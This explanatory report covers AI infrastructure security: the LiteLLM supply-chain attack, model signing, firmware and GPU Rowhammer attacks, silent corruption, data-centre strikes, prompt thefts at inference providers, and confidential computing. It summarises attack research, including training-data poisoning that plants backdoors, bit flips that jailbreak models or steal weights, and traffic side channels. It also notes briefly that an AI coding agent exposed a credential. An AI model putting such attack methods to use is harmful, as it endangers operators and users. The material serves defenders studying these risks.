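In March 2026 attackers known as TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, a library that lets developers send requests to many language models through one interface. It had more than 95 million downloads a month (Paganini, 2026, *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack*). The attackers uploaded two altered versions to PyPI, the public site from which Python programmers install packages. They published version 1.82.7 on 24 March at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*.

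The added code searched the computer for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. It did not change any model. But an operator's cloud credentials may give access to the storage that holds its model weights or its customers' prompts, so stealing credentials can be the first step towards stealing those too.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran automatically when building new versions. Attackers had compromised Trivy earlier and apparently used it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. They then uploaded their own versions directly, bypassing the project's normal release process.

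LiteLLM reports that the altered versions were available for about 40 minutes, while Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* gives about three hours. The longer estimate fits the other evidence better. Integrity360 puts the discovery at 11:48, 69 minutes after the first upload, and LiteLLM itself tells everyone who installed the package before 16:00 to check their systems.

Red Sky Alliance also reports about 3.4 million downloads of the library a day, equivalent to about 94,000 in 40 minutes or 425,000 in three hours. These figures are upper limits on the number of malicious copies downloaded, because many downloads would be of older versions.

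Developers who had "pinned" LiteLLM, meaning they had specified an exact earlier version, did not receive the altered code. Those who accepted the latest version did, including some who had never chosen LiteLLM themselves because another program installed it for them. LiteLLM says its cloud service and official packaged server were unaffected.

Researchers at the company FutureSearch found the malware because of a mistake in it. According to Integrity360, the malware kept starting new copies of itself until their machine crashed. Without that mistake, the altered versions might have stayed available for longer.

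LiteLLM stopped new releases, replaced its credentials and rebuilt its release process. It also checked that earlier packages matched the public source code. It now signs its packaged server so that users can check where a copy came from.

### From a hash to a signature

A large model usually consists of many files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how a publisher computes a hash, or fingerprint, of each file and lists the hashes in a manifest.

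An intruder who controls the download site can replace both the model and the list so that the two still match. The publisher therefore signs the list with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the corresponding public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.

The user's software then hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature and the identity of the signer. A check made only at download would miss changes an intruder might later make to the stored files. Checking each time a server loads the model would detect those changes, but it takes time. At two gigabytes per second, hashing a one-terabyte model takes about eight minutes, though several machines can share the work.

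The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) runs a project that provides these steps for models of any format and size. Publishers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an identity such as an online account. Contributors include people from Google, NVIDIA, Meta and Microsoft (OpenSSF, 2025). NVIDIA claims in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, though the signatures help only users who check them.

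Suppose that a hospital downloads a signed model. The table shows what its checks would reveal in five situations.

| What happened | Hash listed on the download site | Publisher's signature |
|---|---|---|
| The file changed in transit or storage | Fails | Fails |
| An intruder replaced the file and the listed hash | Passes | Fails |
| An impostor published a model under a similar name | Passes | Fails if the hospital checks for the real publisher's identity |
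| A thief signed an altered model with the publisher's key | Passes | Passes |
| The publisher trained on poisoned data and then signed | Passes | Passes |

In the last situation, the publisher unknowingly collected a few hundred poisoned documents, trained the model on them, and signed the result. The signature is genuine, and the hospital receives exactly the file that the publisher signed, including its backdoor. Red Hat lists model and dataset poisoning among the attacks that signing helps to prevent, but signing helps only against changes made after the model is signed.

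The LiteLLM attack resembles the case of the stolen key, because the altered packages came from the project's real account. The attackers bypassed the normal release process, so a separate signature added by that process would have helped users who checked for it. It would not have helped if the attackers had also stolen the signing key or altered the source code before the release.

A signature also stops matching when somebody legitimately changes the model. If a cloud company compresses the weights to save memory, it has to sign the new file itself, and the customer then needs evidence that this file derives from the original. A check at load time also doesn't show an outside customer which model is running, and attestation is designed to provide that evidence.

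### Recording where a model came from

Provenance records cover some of what happened before a model or program was signed. A software bill of materials lists a program's components and their versions, and similar lists for AI can include datasets and the models a new one is derived from. An operator with an accurate list could have searched it on 24 March for the two altered versions of LiteLLM, even if another program had installed them. The entry *PYSEC-2026-2* in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists those versions in a format that software can match automatically.

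Such a list may be wrong or incomplete. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, describe a model's origins without cryptographic verification. A publisher can sign the list, but the signature proves only who issued it. If the publisher does not know that a supplier altered a dataset, the signed list will still be wrong.

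Guo and Tomlinson want operators to track data from its arrival to its influence on the weights. Part of this is practical, since a developer can sign each dataset and record which training runs used it, but measuring how much one document changed a trillion weights is much harder. Google (2025) described signed datasets and tamper-proof records as future goals for the model-signing project, and expected them to speed up the response to a compromise. For example, if researchers found that a dataset was poisoned, its users could quickly identify every model trained on it.

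Detailed records of where data came from cannot show that the data is harmless. A page correctly recorded as coming from a respected newspaper's website may still contain a poisoned comment that a stranger posted beneath the article.

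## Attacks and faults in firmware, chips, power and buildings

A hash or signature can show that a model file is the one its publisher released. But the server that loads the file also depends on firmware, memory chips and a power supply, which most security software doesn't examine.

### Below the operating system

Each server in an AI data centre contains a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller (BMC). It sits on the motherboard, has its own connection to the management zone, and works independently of the server's operating system. Administrators use it to restart the server remotely, read its temperature and power draw, and diagnose faults. The BMC can also change how the server starts and install new firmware (the built-in software that operates a piece of hardware), so an intruder who controls the BMC can do the same.

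Boot firmware runs before anything else when a server starts. It prepares the hardware and loads the operating system, so an attacker who alters it can interfere with the operating system before any security software runs. Reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove the altered firmware, because it is stored in a flash memory chip on the motherboard rather than on the disk. Replacing the disk doesn't help either, unless the attacker hid the malicious code in the disk's start-up partition. Network cards, GPUs and storage controllers also have firmware, so cleaning the motherboard may not be enough.

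Guo and Tomlinson count firmware threats among the most significant for AI data centres. They list known weaknesses in BMCs, such as leaked credentials and insecure remote interfaces, but name no AI data centre where attackers have used them. The lack of a named case is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, since malicious firmware is hard to detect.

Cloud companies usually rent out virtual machines, which keep the company's own software between the customer and the firmware. With "bare-metal" rental, the customer gets full access to the whole server. Guo and Tomlinson identify bare-metal rental and a successful attack on the BMC as the two situations in which attacks on boot firmware become feasible. A malicious customer could rent a server, alter its firmware and return it. The next customer would then get a clean operating system on a compromised machine. Operators can reduce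 this risk by rewriting the firmware between customers and using a hardware root of trust to check it at every start.

### Flipped bits in GPU memory

Customers who share a GPU face a different risk, from programs running beside their own. Memory chips store bits as electric charge, and repeatedly accessing one row of cells can drain charge from nearby rows until some bits change. This effect, called Rowhammer, can let a program alter data it has no permission to change. Researchers have studied it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

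In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a separate graphics card. They tested three NVIDIA GPUs and flipped eight bits on the RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They found no flips on the RTX 3080 or on the A100, a data centre GPU with high-bandwidth memory.

The researchers then used four of the eight flips against five image-recognition models. They made 50 attempts per model with each flip and reported the worst result. Two of the flips cut average accuracy from 71 percent to less than 0.1 percent, which is no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The other two lowered every model's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

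The effect of a flip depends on which part of a number it changes. Each weight was a 16-bit number, in which some bits set the scale and others the digits. Changing the highest scale bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. The two harmless flips changed digit bits, which altered a weight by about 6 percent at most.

Only one card had shown bit flips in 2025, so it might have been unusually weak. Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards in *GDDRHammer* and found nearly every A6000 vulnerable. Another attack, GeForge, also flipped bits on the RTX 3060, a consumer card, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*. Later attacks produced far more flips. The table shows the rates for each attack with error correction switched off. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) compiled the rates for the earlier attacks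 and measured the rates for their own in *GPUThor*.

| Attack | GPU | Flipped bits per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

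A higher rate of bit flips gives an attacker more targets, but even a few flips can be enough. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used flipped bits to gain access to all of a GPU's memory, including other users' data. They read a language model's weights, so an attacker could also use this method to steal a model. They also changed a single instruction in a software library that models use for calculations, which reduced accuracy from as much as 80 percent to zero. The weights did not change, so their hash would still have matched. Finally, they took control of the whole computer.

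Lin and colleagues also cite earlier research in which flipped bits jailbroke language models, making them answer requests they would normally refuse. People who only ask ordinary questions might never notice that change, though they would soon notice a model that gets everything wrong.

### What error correction costs and misses

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits to detect and repair damaged data. On these workstation cards, it can repair one flipped bit in a block of 16 bytes and detect two, but three may go unnoticed or cause a faulty repair. Lin and colleagues found in 2025 that it slowed machine-learning tasks on the A6000 by 3 to 10 percent. It also takes up about 6.5 percent of the memory, or roughly 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes. Lin and colleagues considered these losses acceptable for stopping their attack, but GPUBreach found two cloud providers that left error correction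 off by default.

GPUThor can defeat error correction. With error correction off, Lin and colleagues found 387 places on their four cards where two bits in the same block flipped, and two places where three did. They could repeat the attack with error correction on for only one card, the A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the others did not offer that option. There, the attack caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error stopped every program on the GPU and forced a reset. If recovery takes about 20 minutes, an attacker could keep the card out of service for almost a quarter of the time. The researchers also took control of the host computer with error correction on, after about four days of preparation.

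NVIDIA updated its guidance in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers, NVIDIA advises operators to combine error correction with hardware isolation that restricts which parts of the computer's main memory the GPU can reach. NVIDIA claims that this isolation can "block or substantially limit" the takeover of the host. Lin and colleagues took over the host even with isolation on, using the one silent error they found on that card, so it is safer to assume that isolation limits such attacks but does not always block them.

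None of this shows that anyone can attack the largest models this way. Those models run mainly on accelerators with high-bandwidth memory, and neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor flipped any bits on such a card. GPUThor also failed on the newer workstation cards tested. But other researchers have used specialised test equipment to flip bits in an older type of high-bandwidth memory, so a better attack might work on the accelerators too.

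### Faulty chips that report no error

Silent data corruption occurs when a faulty chip returns a wrong number with no error message. Error-correcting memory can't catch this, because the number was already wrong when it reached the memory.

Even a rare defect is likely to appear somewhere in a large cluster. If one accelerator in 10,000 were defective, a cluster of 100 would have a 1 percent chance of containing at least one defective accelerator, while a cluster of 20,000 would have an 86 percent chance.

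Google's Gemini team estimated in 2023 that silent corruption could affect its training every one to two weeks, according to *TrainSDC* (2026). At that rate, a 90-day training run would have between six and 13 such events. Other operators can't use this estimate to work out how many of their own chips are faulty, because it covers only Google's training.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared training on healthy machines with training on faulty ones that a cloud company's automated checks had removed from service. The errors in individual calculations were mostly small, but the models still ended up with different weights from those trained on healthy machines. In some cases the training loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, suddenly jumped.

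Operators can watch for such jumps. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, developed a method that detects potentially harmful updates to the weights and repeats the latest training step. It worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. *TrainSDC* adds that the biggest immediate errors are not always the most harmful, since some fade while other errors bias every later update. A detector that looks only for large jumps could miss these lasting errors.

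Corruption during training affects customers' trust less than corruption during inference. Testers examine the finished weights, including any damage from training, so their results still apply to the model that customers use. Corruption during inference can change an answer after the tests are over.

### Telling a fault from sabotage

A memory error can come from an attack or a failing chip, and the error alone doesn't show which. NVIDIA treats a card as defective and eligible for replacement after nine uncorrectable errors in one section of memory. Under attack, an NVIDIA A6000 card reached that threshold within 18 hours. A technician who saw only the error count would probably return the card and never look for an attacker. Security staff could also make the opposite mistake and spend weeks looking for an intruder when the cause is a failing chip.

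Some checks catch both because they only test whether the result is right:

| Check | Faulty processor | Altered weights in memory | Altered software library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the calculation on a separate, clean machine | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Hashing the weights in memory | Misses it | Detects it | Misses it |
| Asking questions with known answers | Detects it if those answers change | Detects it if those answers change | Detects it if those answers change |

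Repeating every calculation would double the amount of computation, so operators might repeat only a sample. If they repeated a random 1 percent of training steps, they would have about a 99 percent chance of catching a defect that had corrupted 500 steps, but only a 1 percent chance of catching a saboteur who had altered a single step. Sampling is therefore much better at catching persistent faults than at catching careful attackers. An attacker who controls the management zone may also be able to alter both copies of the calculation.

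Operators can also monitor memory errors, since a sudden rise may mean either an attack or a failing card. Lin and colleagues warn that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and that silent errors do not trigger the system that replaces damaged rows. When the count rises, staff can take the card out of service before they know the cause. They still need to find it, because replacing the card won't stop an attacker who can rent the next one.

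### Power, cooling, parts and cables

Accelerators turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a site that loses its cooling soon has to shut down its computers. Industrial control systems run the pumps, chillers and power equipment. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attacks on these systems can interrupt service, and that tenants might deliberately cause harm through their power use and heat output. An attack by a tenant may be hard to distinguish from a demanding training job. Temperature readings from the servers may also be false if an attacker controls the baseboard management controllers (BMCs). Separate sensors and manual shut-off switches help because they don't rely on the same network as the systems under attack.

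Tampering can also happen before the equipment arrives. Data centres buy components worldwide, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that states and other attackers may target servers, accelerators and network equipment to install backdoors or prepare sabotage. They say the rush for AI hardware has made the supply chain concentrated and poorly secured, but they do not describe a confirmed case of tampered AI hardware.

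Governments worry most about components from rival states, which could order a manufacturer to cooperate. Avoiding those manufacturers reduces this risk, but a server assembled in a friendly country may still contain parts from elsewhere. As with poisoned models, a genuine signature on firmware doesn't rule out a backdoor. Buying from several suppliers limits the damage one of them can do, though this is difficult for the most advanced chips, which only a few companies make.

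When several sites train one model together, encryption can stop an eavesdropper from reading the data on the cables between them and can reveal changes made in transit, but it can't prevent somebody from cutting a cable. A cut can halt training even at undamaged sites, because they can no longer exchange gradients. Encryption also doesn't protect against a false gradient calculated at one site, because that site will encrypt it and send it to the others.

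### The strikes of 1 March 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud company, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in retaliation for US and Israeli strikes. AWS at first said only that "objects" had hit a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) at about 4:30 pm local time and started a fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. AWS later confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

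Emergency crews cut the power after the fire, according to Outlook Business' *AWS UAE Data Center Hit Amid Iran-Israel War, Regional Services Disrupted* (2026), and AWS said that water used to fight fires had added to the damage from the drones. About 60 AWS services were disrupted. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* lists banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery among the online services affected.

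AWS divides its UAE region into three availability zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* reports that the strikes left two zones "significantly impaired" and that some services in the third had problems because they depended on the other two. A war threatens all three zones at once, so the risk of losing two can't be calculated as if zones failed independently. On that assumption, if each zone had a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day, two would fail together on about three days in a million.

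Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026) reports that AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions. A customer who moved from the UAE to nearby Bahrain would have faced a second outage, because drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later that month, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). A bank legally required to keep its data in the country might not have been able to move at all.

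*Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that the Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers. The published accounts describe ordinary cloud services going down and do not mention damage to AI training. The US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on AWS, but did not disclose whether the strikes affected it.

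NIST's July workshop on AI data centres covered physical security, but any workshop on the subject probably would have, even without the strikes.

### How an outage differs from theft or tampering

Users notice an outage at once, so a customer whose payment fails can try another bank or pay in cash. If someone steals her prompts, she may never find out, and restoring the service won't make them private again. If someone tampers with the model, she may act on a false answer because everything appears to work.

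An outage can do more harm than theft or tampering. A hospital that relies on AI to read urgent scans may lose more from an hour without the service than from the theft of the model's weights. But an outage doesn't make the hospital's earlier results less reliable, whereas evidence of tampering would force it to recheck every scan read since the earliest date the attack could have begun.

The response to an outage can also create risks of theft and tampering. An operator in a hurry may send requests to a smaller, untested backup model, or copy weights and customers' data to a less secure site. Operators can test the backup model in advance and secure the backup site to the same standard as the main one, but they then pay for capacity that is idle most of the time.

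## Protecting customers' data on shared machines

Even without an emergency backup, a single prompt exists in several places, and different people can read it in each.

### One prompt from device to log

Suppose a programmer pastes a configuration file containing a database password into a coding assistant and asks why her program can't reach the database. The table shows what happens to her prompt and gives typical times, which vary between services.

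| Where the prompt is | Who could read it | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Her device | Anyone who controls the device | Until she or the app deletes the conversation |
| Gateway | The gateway company's administrators | Under a second, or much longer if the gateway records content |
| Queue on the inference server | The operator's administrators | Usually under a second, longer at busy times |
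| Accelerator memory | The same administrators, or another tenant if the separation fails | Seconds, plus any time before new data overwrite it |
| Cache | The same people | Minutes to about a day |
| Log | Support and security staff, and anyone with a login to the log storage | Days, months or indefinitely |

An intruder with the access of anyone in the middle column can read the prompt too.

The gateway may belong to a company the programmer has never heard of. The finance company Ramp runs one that gives customers access to models from several developers. According to *Router*, its listing in Slack's app directory, the gateway records prompts and answers by default and keeps them for a year. Customers can switch off recording, but this does not delete existing records.

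Gateways may also store the keys that customers use to pay for models. In October 2026 an intruder reached an old system at OpenCode, which makes software for AI coding agents, and may have obtained such keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. OpenCode said the breach affected 1.4 percent of the service's users and linked it to a large distillation attack. Stolen keys would help a distiller because its requests would appear to come from honest customers.

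Once an accelerator is free, it keeps the conversation's intermediate results in its high-bandwidth memory. Guo and Tomlinson call these stored results the key-value cache. The cache holds numbers instead of words, but someone with the same model could guess words, compute their numbers and look for a match. Many services keep the cache for a while so they can skip some work if another prompt starts the same way.

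Customers' data usually last longest in logs. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that providers keep prompts for purposes such as training, safety and abuse monitoring. A provider that promises not to train on customers' data may therefore still keep the data after answering, as Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data* points out.

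Deleting logs quickly helps less if an intruder can keep coming back. In April 2025 researchers found an unprotected server on which the app maker Vyro AI kept two to seven days of logs, including prompts and login tokens (Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data*). The server had been visible to specialised search engines since mid-February. Anyone who copied the logs every two days from then on could have collected about two months of prompts.

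### What encryption leaves readable

Encryption in transit stops someone on the programmer's network from reading her password, but the gateway has to decrypt the prompt to filter it and choose a server. IT之家's *近 200 万条请求揭开 AI 隐私漏洞* notes that a request may cross several platforms, each of which decrypts it. If three companies run those platforms, all three could read the prompt even if every connection between them is encrypted.

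Encryption at rest protects stored data if somebody steals a disk. It does little against an intruder with a valid login, because the storage system decrypts files for authorised users. It also doesn't protect a prompt while the chips are processing it. Confidential computing is meant to protect data at that stage.

Encryption also leaves the size and timing of messages visible. Chat services usually send an answer in small pieces as the model generates it, and longer pieces make larger encrypted packets. In November 2025 McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft published *Whisper Leak*, a study of what an eavesdropper could infer from packet sizes and timing. They trained classifiers to recognise conversations about one topic, the legality of money laundering, and tested them on traffic from 28 models.

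For many models, the classifiers scored above 98 percent on a measure that combines finding the right conversations with avoiding false alarms. The researchers also simulated surveillance in which only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For many models, every conversation the classifier flagged was about the topic, but it found only 5 to 20 percent of the conversations that were. At those rates, someone who asked about the topic ten times would have a 40 to 89 percent chance of being flagged at least once, assuming each conversation's chance of being flagged is independent of the others.

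The study found no false alarms, but it tested only about 11,700 unrelated questions. An attack that wrongly flags one in 4,000 could pass that test by chance, yet in the simulated surveillance it would raise two or three false alarms for every real conversation about the topic. An eavesdropper also learns only whether a conversation matches a topic chosen in advance, and can't read the programmer's password.

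OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer, so that packet size reveals less. Mistral made a similar change, and xAI introduced protections. Microsoft judged that its fix had removed the practical risk. McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, sending several tokens together, and adding fake packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. Padding uses extra bandwidth, and grouping tokens makes the answer appear in bursts.

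Response times can also reveal information about one customer's prompts to another. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues found that seven providers shared cached results between customers. An unusually fast response could therefore show that somebody had recently sent a prompt with the same opening. An attacker has to guess that opening, so the method is better for confirming a suspicion than for discovering a secret. Keeping a separate cache for each customer prevents this leak, but the operator then has to repeat some calculations.

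### How operators separate tenants

Containers are the lightest barrier between tenants. A container packages a program with the files it needs, but all containers on a machine share the kernel, the core of the operating system. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to GPUs. An attacker could use a malicious container to take control of the whole machine and read other tenants' data. Wiz estimated that 37 percent of cloud environments had the vulnerable software. The flaw was most dangerous where different customers' containers ran on the same machine, which was probably the case in far fewer environments. NVIDIA released a fix.

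A flaw in the shared kernel can also put every user of a machine at risk. Penn State ICDS's *Security Advisory 2026-05-07* (2026) describes how the university's computing institute dealt with one such flaw, Dirty Frag. The exploit needed kernel modules that the university's cluster did not normally load, so staff disabled them without restarting the machines or interrupting anyone's work.

Virtual machines are a stronger barrier because each has its own kernel. But when virtual machines share a GPU, their tenants also depend on the software that divides it. In July 2025, NVIDIA disclosed flaws in that software, including one that might let a malicious virtual machine run code or read data outside its boundaries.

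Some accelerators can be divided in hardware, with separate memory and computing units for each tenant. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023), Zhang, Allen and colleagues found that the partitions they tested still shared a component that translates memory addresses, which two cooperating programs could use to pass messages between partitions. Malware already in a tenant's partition could send data out this way, but the shared component alone would not let a stranger read that tenant's prompts.

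When customers take turns on an accelerator, one customer's data may still be in its memory when the next customer's program starts. Sorensen and Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this in *LeftoverLocals* in January 2024. Some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear a small, fast area of memory between programs. On one AMD card, a spying program recovered about 181 megabytes for each question to a 7-billion-parameter model, enough to reconstruct the answers closely. The spying program had to run on the same GPU, and the researchers did not find the problem on NVIDIA GPUs. Clearing the memory between programs prevents the leak.

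Network isolation limits which machines can communicate, but it can't stop an intruder who logs in as someone with permission. On 17 November 2026 an attacker used stolen credentials to enter Rackspace Spot, a low-cost cloud service. According to TechRadar's *Rackspace forced to shut down Spot cloud platform following security breach*, the attacker started containers inside customers' own systems and read passwords and keys stored there. The attacker didn't need a flaw in a kernel or GPU driver to do this. Rackspace learned of the intrusion from a customer a day later and then decided to close the service.

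### The prompt thefts of 2026

OpenRouter is a gateway that passes requests to many independent inference providers. It labelled some endpoints (each one provider's version of one model) as eligible for zero data retention, which means the provider does not store the prompt. Between July and November 2026, HD Moore and colleagues at the security company Dragos tested what happened to prompts sent to AI services.

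Researchers sent about two million prompts, each containing a web link or fake credential that existed nowhere else. If somebody opened the link or tried the credential, the prompt must have leaked. Dragos published the results on 19 November, according to Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers*.

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) gives the fullest account. Attackers had been stealing data from three inference providers, in one case since mid-July, and none of the three knew until the researchers told them. The largest theft involved about 200 keys for Amazon's cloud, which Dragos had sent, each in a single request to a single provider, during a few short periods in late October. Attackers stole every request sent in those periods and used the keys to make tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's services.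 Some of the keys were in requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the attacker was probably copying traffic as it arrived. Dragos concluded that the attackers had almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in, because sellers on a marketplace for cheap inference switched on logging and collected the requests they handled. One gateway sent some traffic to this marketplace without telling customers, and one of the planted keys passed through it to a seller in France, who tested the key.

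Dragos also found prompts at an unnamed Chinese AI developer. The developer's systems opened links from more than half of the test prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. Prompts sent to American companies hosting the same models led to the same visits. An automated safety check might explain a visit alone, but one link appeared in a Chinese workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

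On 22 November OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers, withdrawn zero-retention eligibility from 125 endpoints and notified every customer who might be affected. It said its own systems had not been breached. Some of the 125 endpoints lost their eligibility only as a precaution, until they pass validation, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*.

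Reports conflict about which providers OpenRouter removed. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* both name Together AI, Phala and Novita, but both draw on the same report by BleepingComputer. Network Security Magazine says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the three. All three companies have published explanations of their own, which ENTER.CO summarises:

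| Company | Its explanation | Affected requests |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential, and an outsider downloaded stored samples of prompts | Some from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that was processing requests | 21 and 22 October, possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | A configuration error sent some requests to the model's developer, MiniMax | Some from 28 May to 11 November |

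Novita describes a mistake rather than an intrusion. Even if these are the providers that OpenRouter removed, they may therefore not be the three in which Dragos found attackers. A fourth company, Atlas Cloud, voluntarily withdrew its models while it completed security tests.

The planted secrets can prove that a prompt leaked but not that a provider is safe, because a thief may copy a key and never use it. If a thief tried only one stolen key in 100, ten planted keys would expose the theft about 10 percent of the time, and 200 would expose it about 87 percent. The study also doesn't show how common leaks are across the industry.

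### Fireworks and Lightning AI

Fireworks confirmed that it was breached twice in October 2026. In the second breach, intruders reached its development machines through an outside cloud company, according to Greig. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, reports that they accessed tens of thousands of files. Even a limited number of business accounts can hold data about many people. Uber, one of the affected customers, notified almost 150,000 drivers that their personal data had been stolen, Инк reports.

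Hackers stole chat transcripts from fewer than 1 percent of customers' workspaces on the workspace app Notion. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that most of the transcripts could not be linked to an account. But they still contained whatever people had typed, including any passwords. Citing Notion's notice, UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that Fireworks alerted its partners on 2 November, nine days after the second intrusion, and that Notion's staff at first believed only artificial test data had leaked. They confirmed the full list of stolen data on 8 November.

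An attacker used stolen prompts to tamper with software at the code editor Cursor. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, the attacker used a key exposed by Fireworks AI to copy records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025. Some records contained working credentials, which gave the attacker access to Cursor's internal tools. On 29 October the attacker replaced an extension in Cursor's marketplace with an altered version, which up to 5,000 users received. Cursor said the breach did not affect customers who had used its Privacy Mode.

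There is much less evidence for the breach at Lightning AI. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list the company among recent victims but give no date, description or company statement, so the report is best treated as unconfirmed. They also argue that Anthropic's measures against distillation have made inference providers targets. OpenCode's account of its breach fits that explanation, while Fireworks blamed a criminal group seeking money.

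### A promise of zero retention and a guarantee

A contract for zero data retention obliges a company to delete prompts or never store them. It may entitle the customer to compensation, but it doesn't change who can read a prompt while the machines process it. As Moore said of the thefts, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside."

The three companies' explanations show where such a promise helps. If Together AI had never stored the samples, nobody could have downloaded them. At Phala, the attacker controlled a server handling live requests, so deleting the requests afterwards would not have helped. If Novita had deleted every prompt, MiniMax would still have had copies.

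Providers can also change their retention terms. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic began to require 30-day retention for its most capable models, so that it could detect attacks spread over several requests. Business Today's *Zero retention vs data logs* quotes Anthropic's prediction that the decision would be "unpopular with customers". An American utility cancelled a planned test of one of these models because Anthropic would not agree to irrevocable zero retention, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. OpenAI still offers zero retention to eligible business customers and was testing automated checks that would keep prompts hidden from its staff.

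A technical guarantee would make it impossible for the provider to read or keep the prompt, even if its staff wanted to. Customers can get close to this by running a model themselves. The aerospace company Northrop Grumman runs open models on servers with no outside connection, so no provider receives its prompts, though its own administrators might still read them. Running a model this way costs more than renting a service and rules out models whose developers keep the weights private.

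OpenRouter plans to use Dragos' method permanently to check where providers send requests. Customers can also remove secrets before a prompt leaves their own systems. Network Security Magazine recommends filters that recognise common types of key, but warns that they miss sensitive text in other forms. The programmer could have replaced her database password with a placeholder and received the same answer, but a patient asking about her symptoms has to include them.

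## Confidential computing and remote attestation

When a prompt has to include sensitive details, the user's privacy depends on who else can read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent the operator from reading this data by keeping it in a hardware-protected area. Remote attestation gives the user evidence that such an area exists and shows which code is running in it. The hardware signs this evidence because an operator could easily write software that falsely reports that it is protected.

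### From the chip to the signed report

The evidence starts with a hardware root of trust, a small part of the processor that holds a secret key and start-up code fixed at the factory. When the machine starts, this code hashes the first piece of firmware before running it. The firmware then hashes the next stage, such as the program that loads the operating system, and so on. This process is called measured boot. The processor keeps the result in a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

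new value = hash(old value, hash of the next stage)

If an intruder changes the second of three boot stages, the register's value changes at that point, and so does every value computed from it. Malicious code in the third stage can't restore the expected value, because it would have to find an input that hashes to a chosen result. But measured boot only keeps a record, so a machine with altered firmware still starts, and somebody has to check the record to notice.

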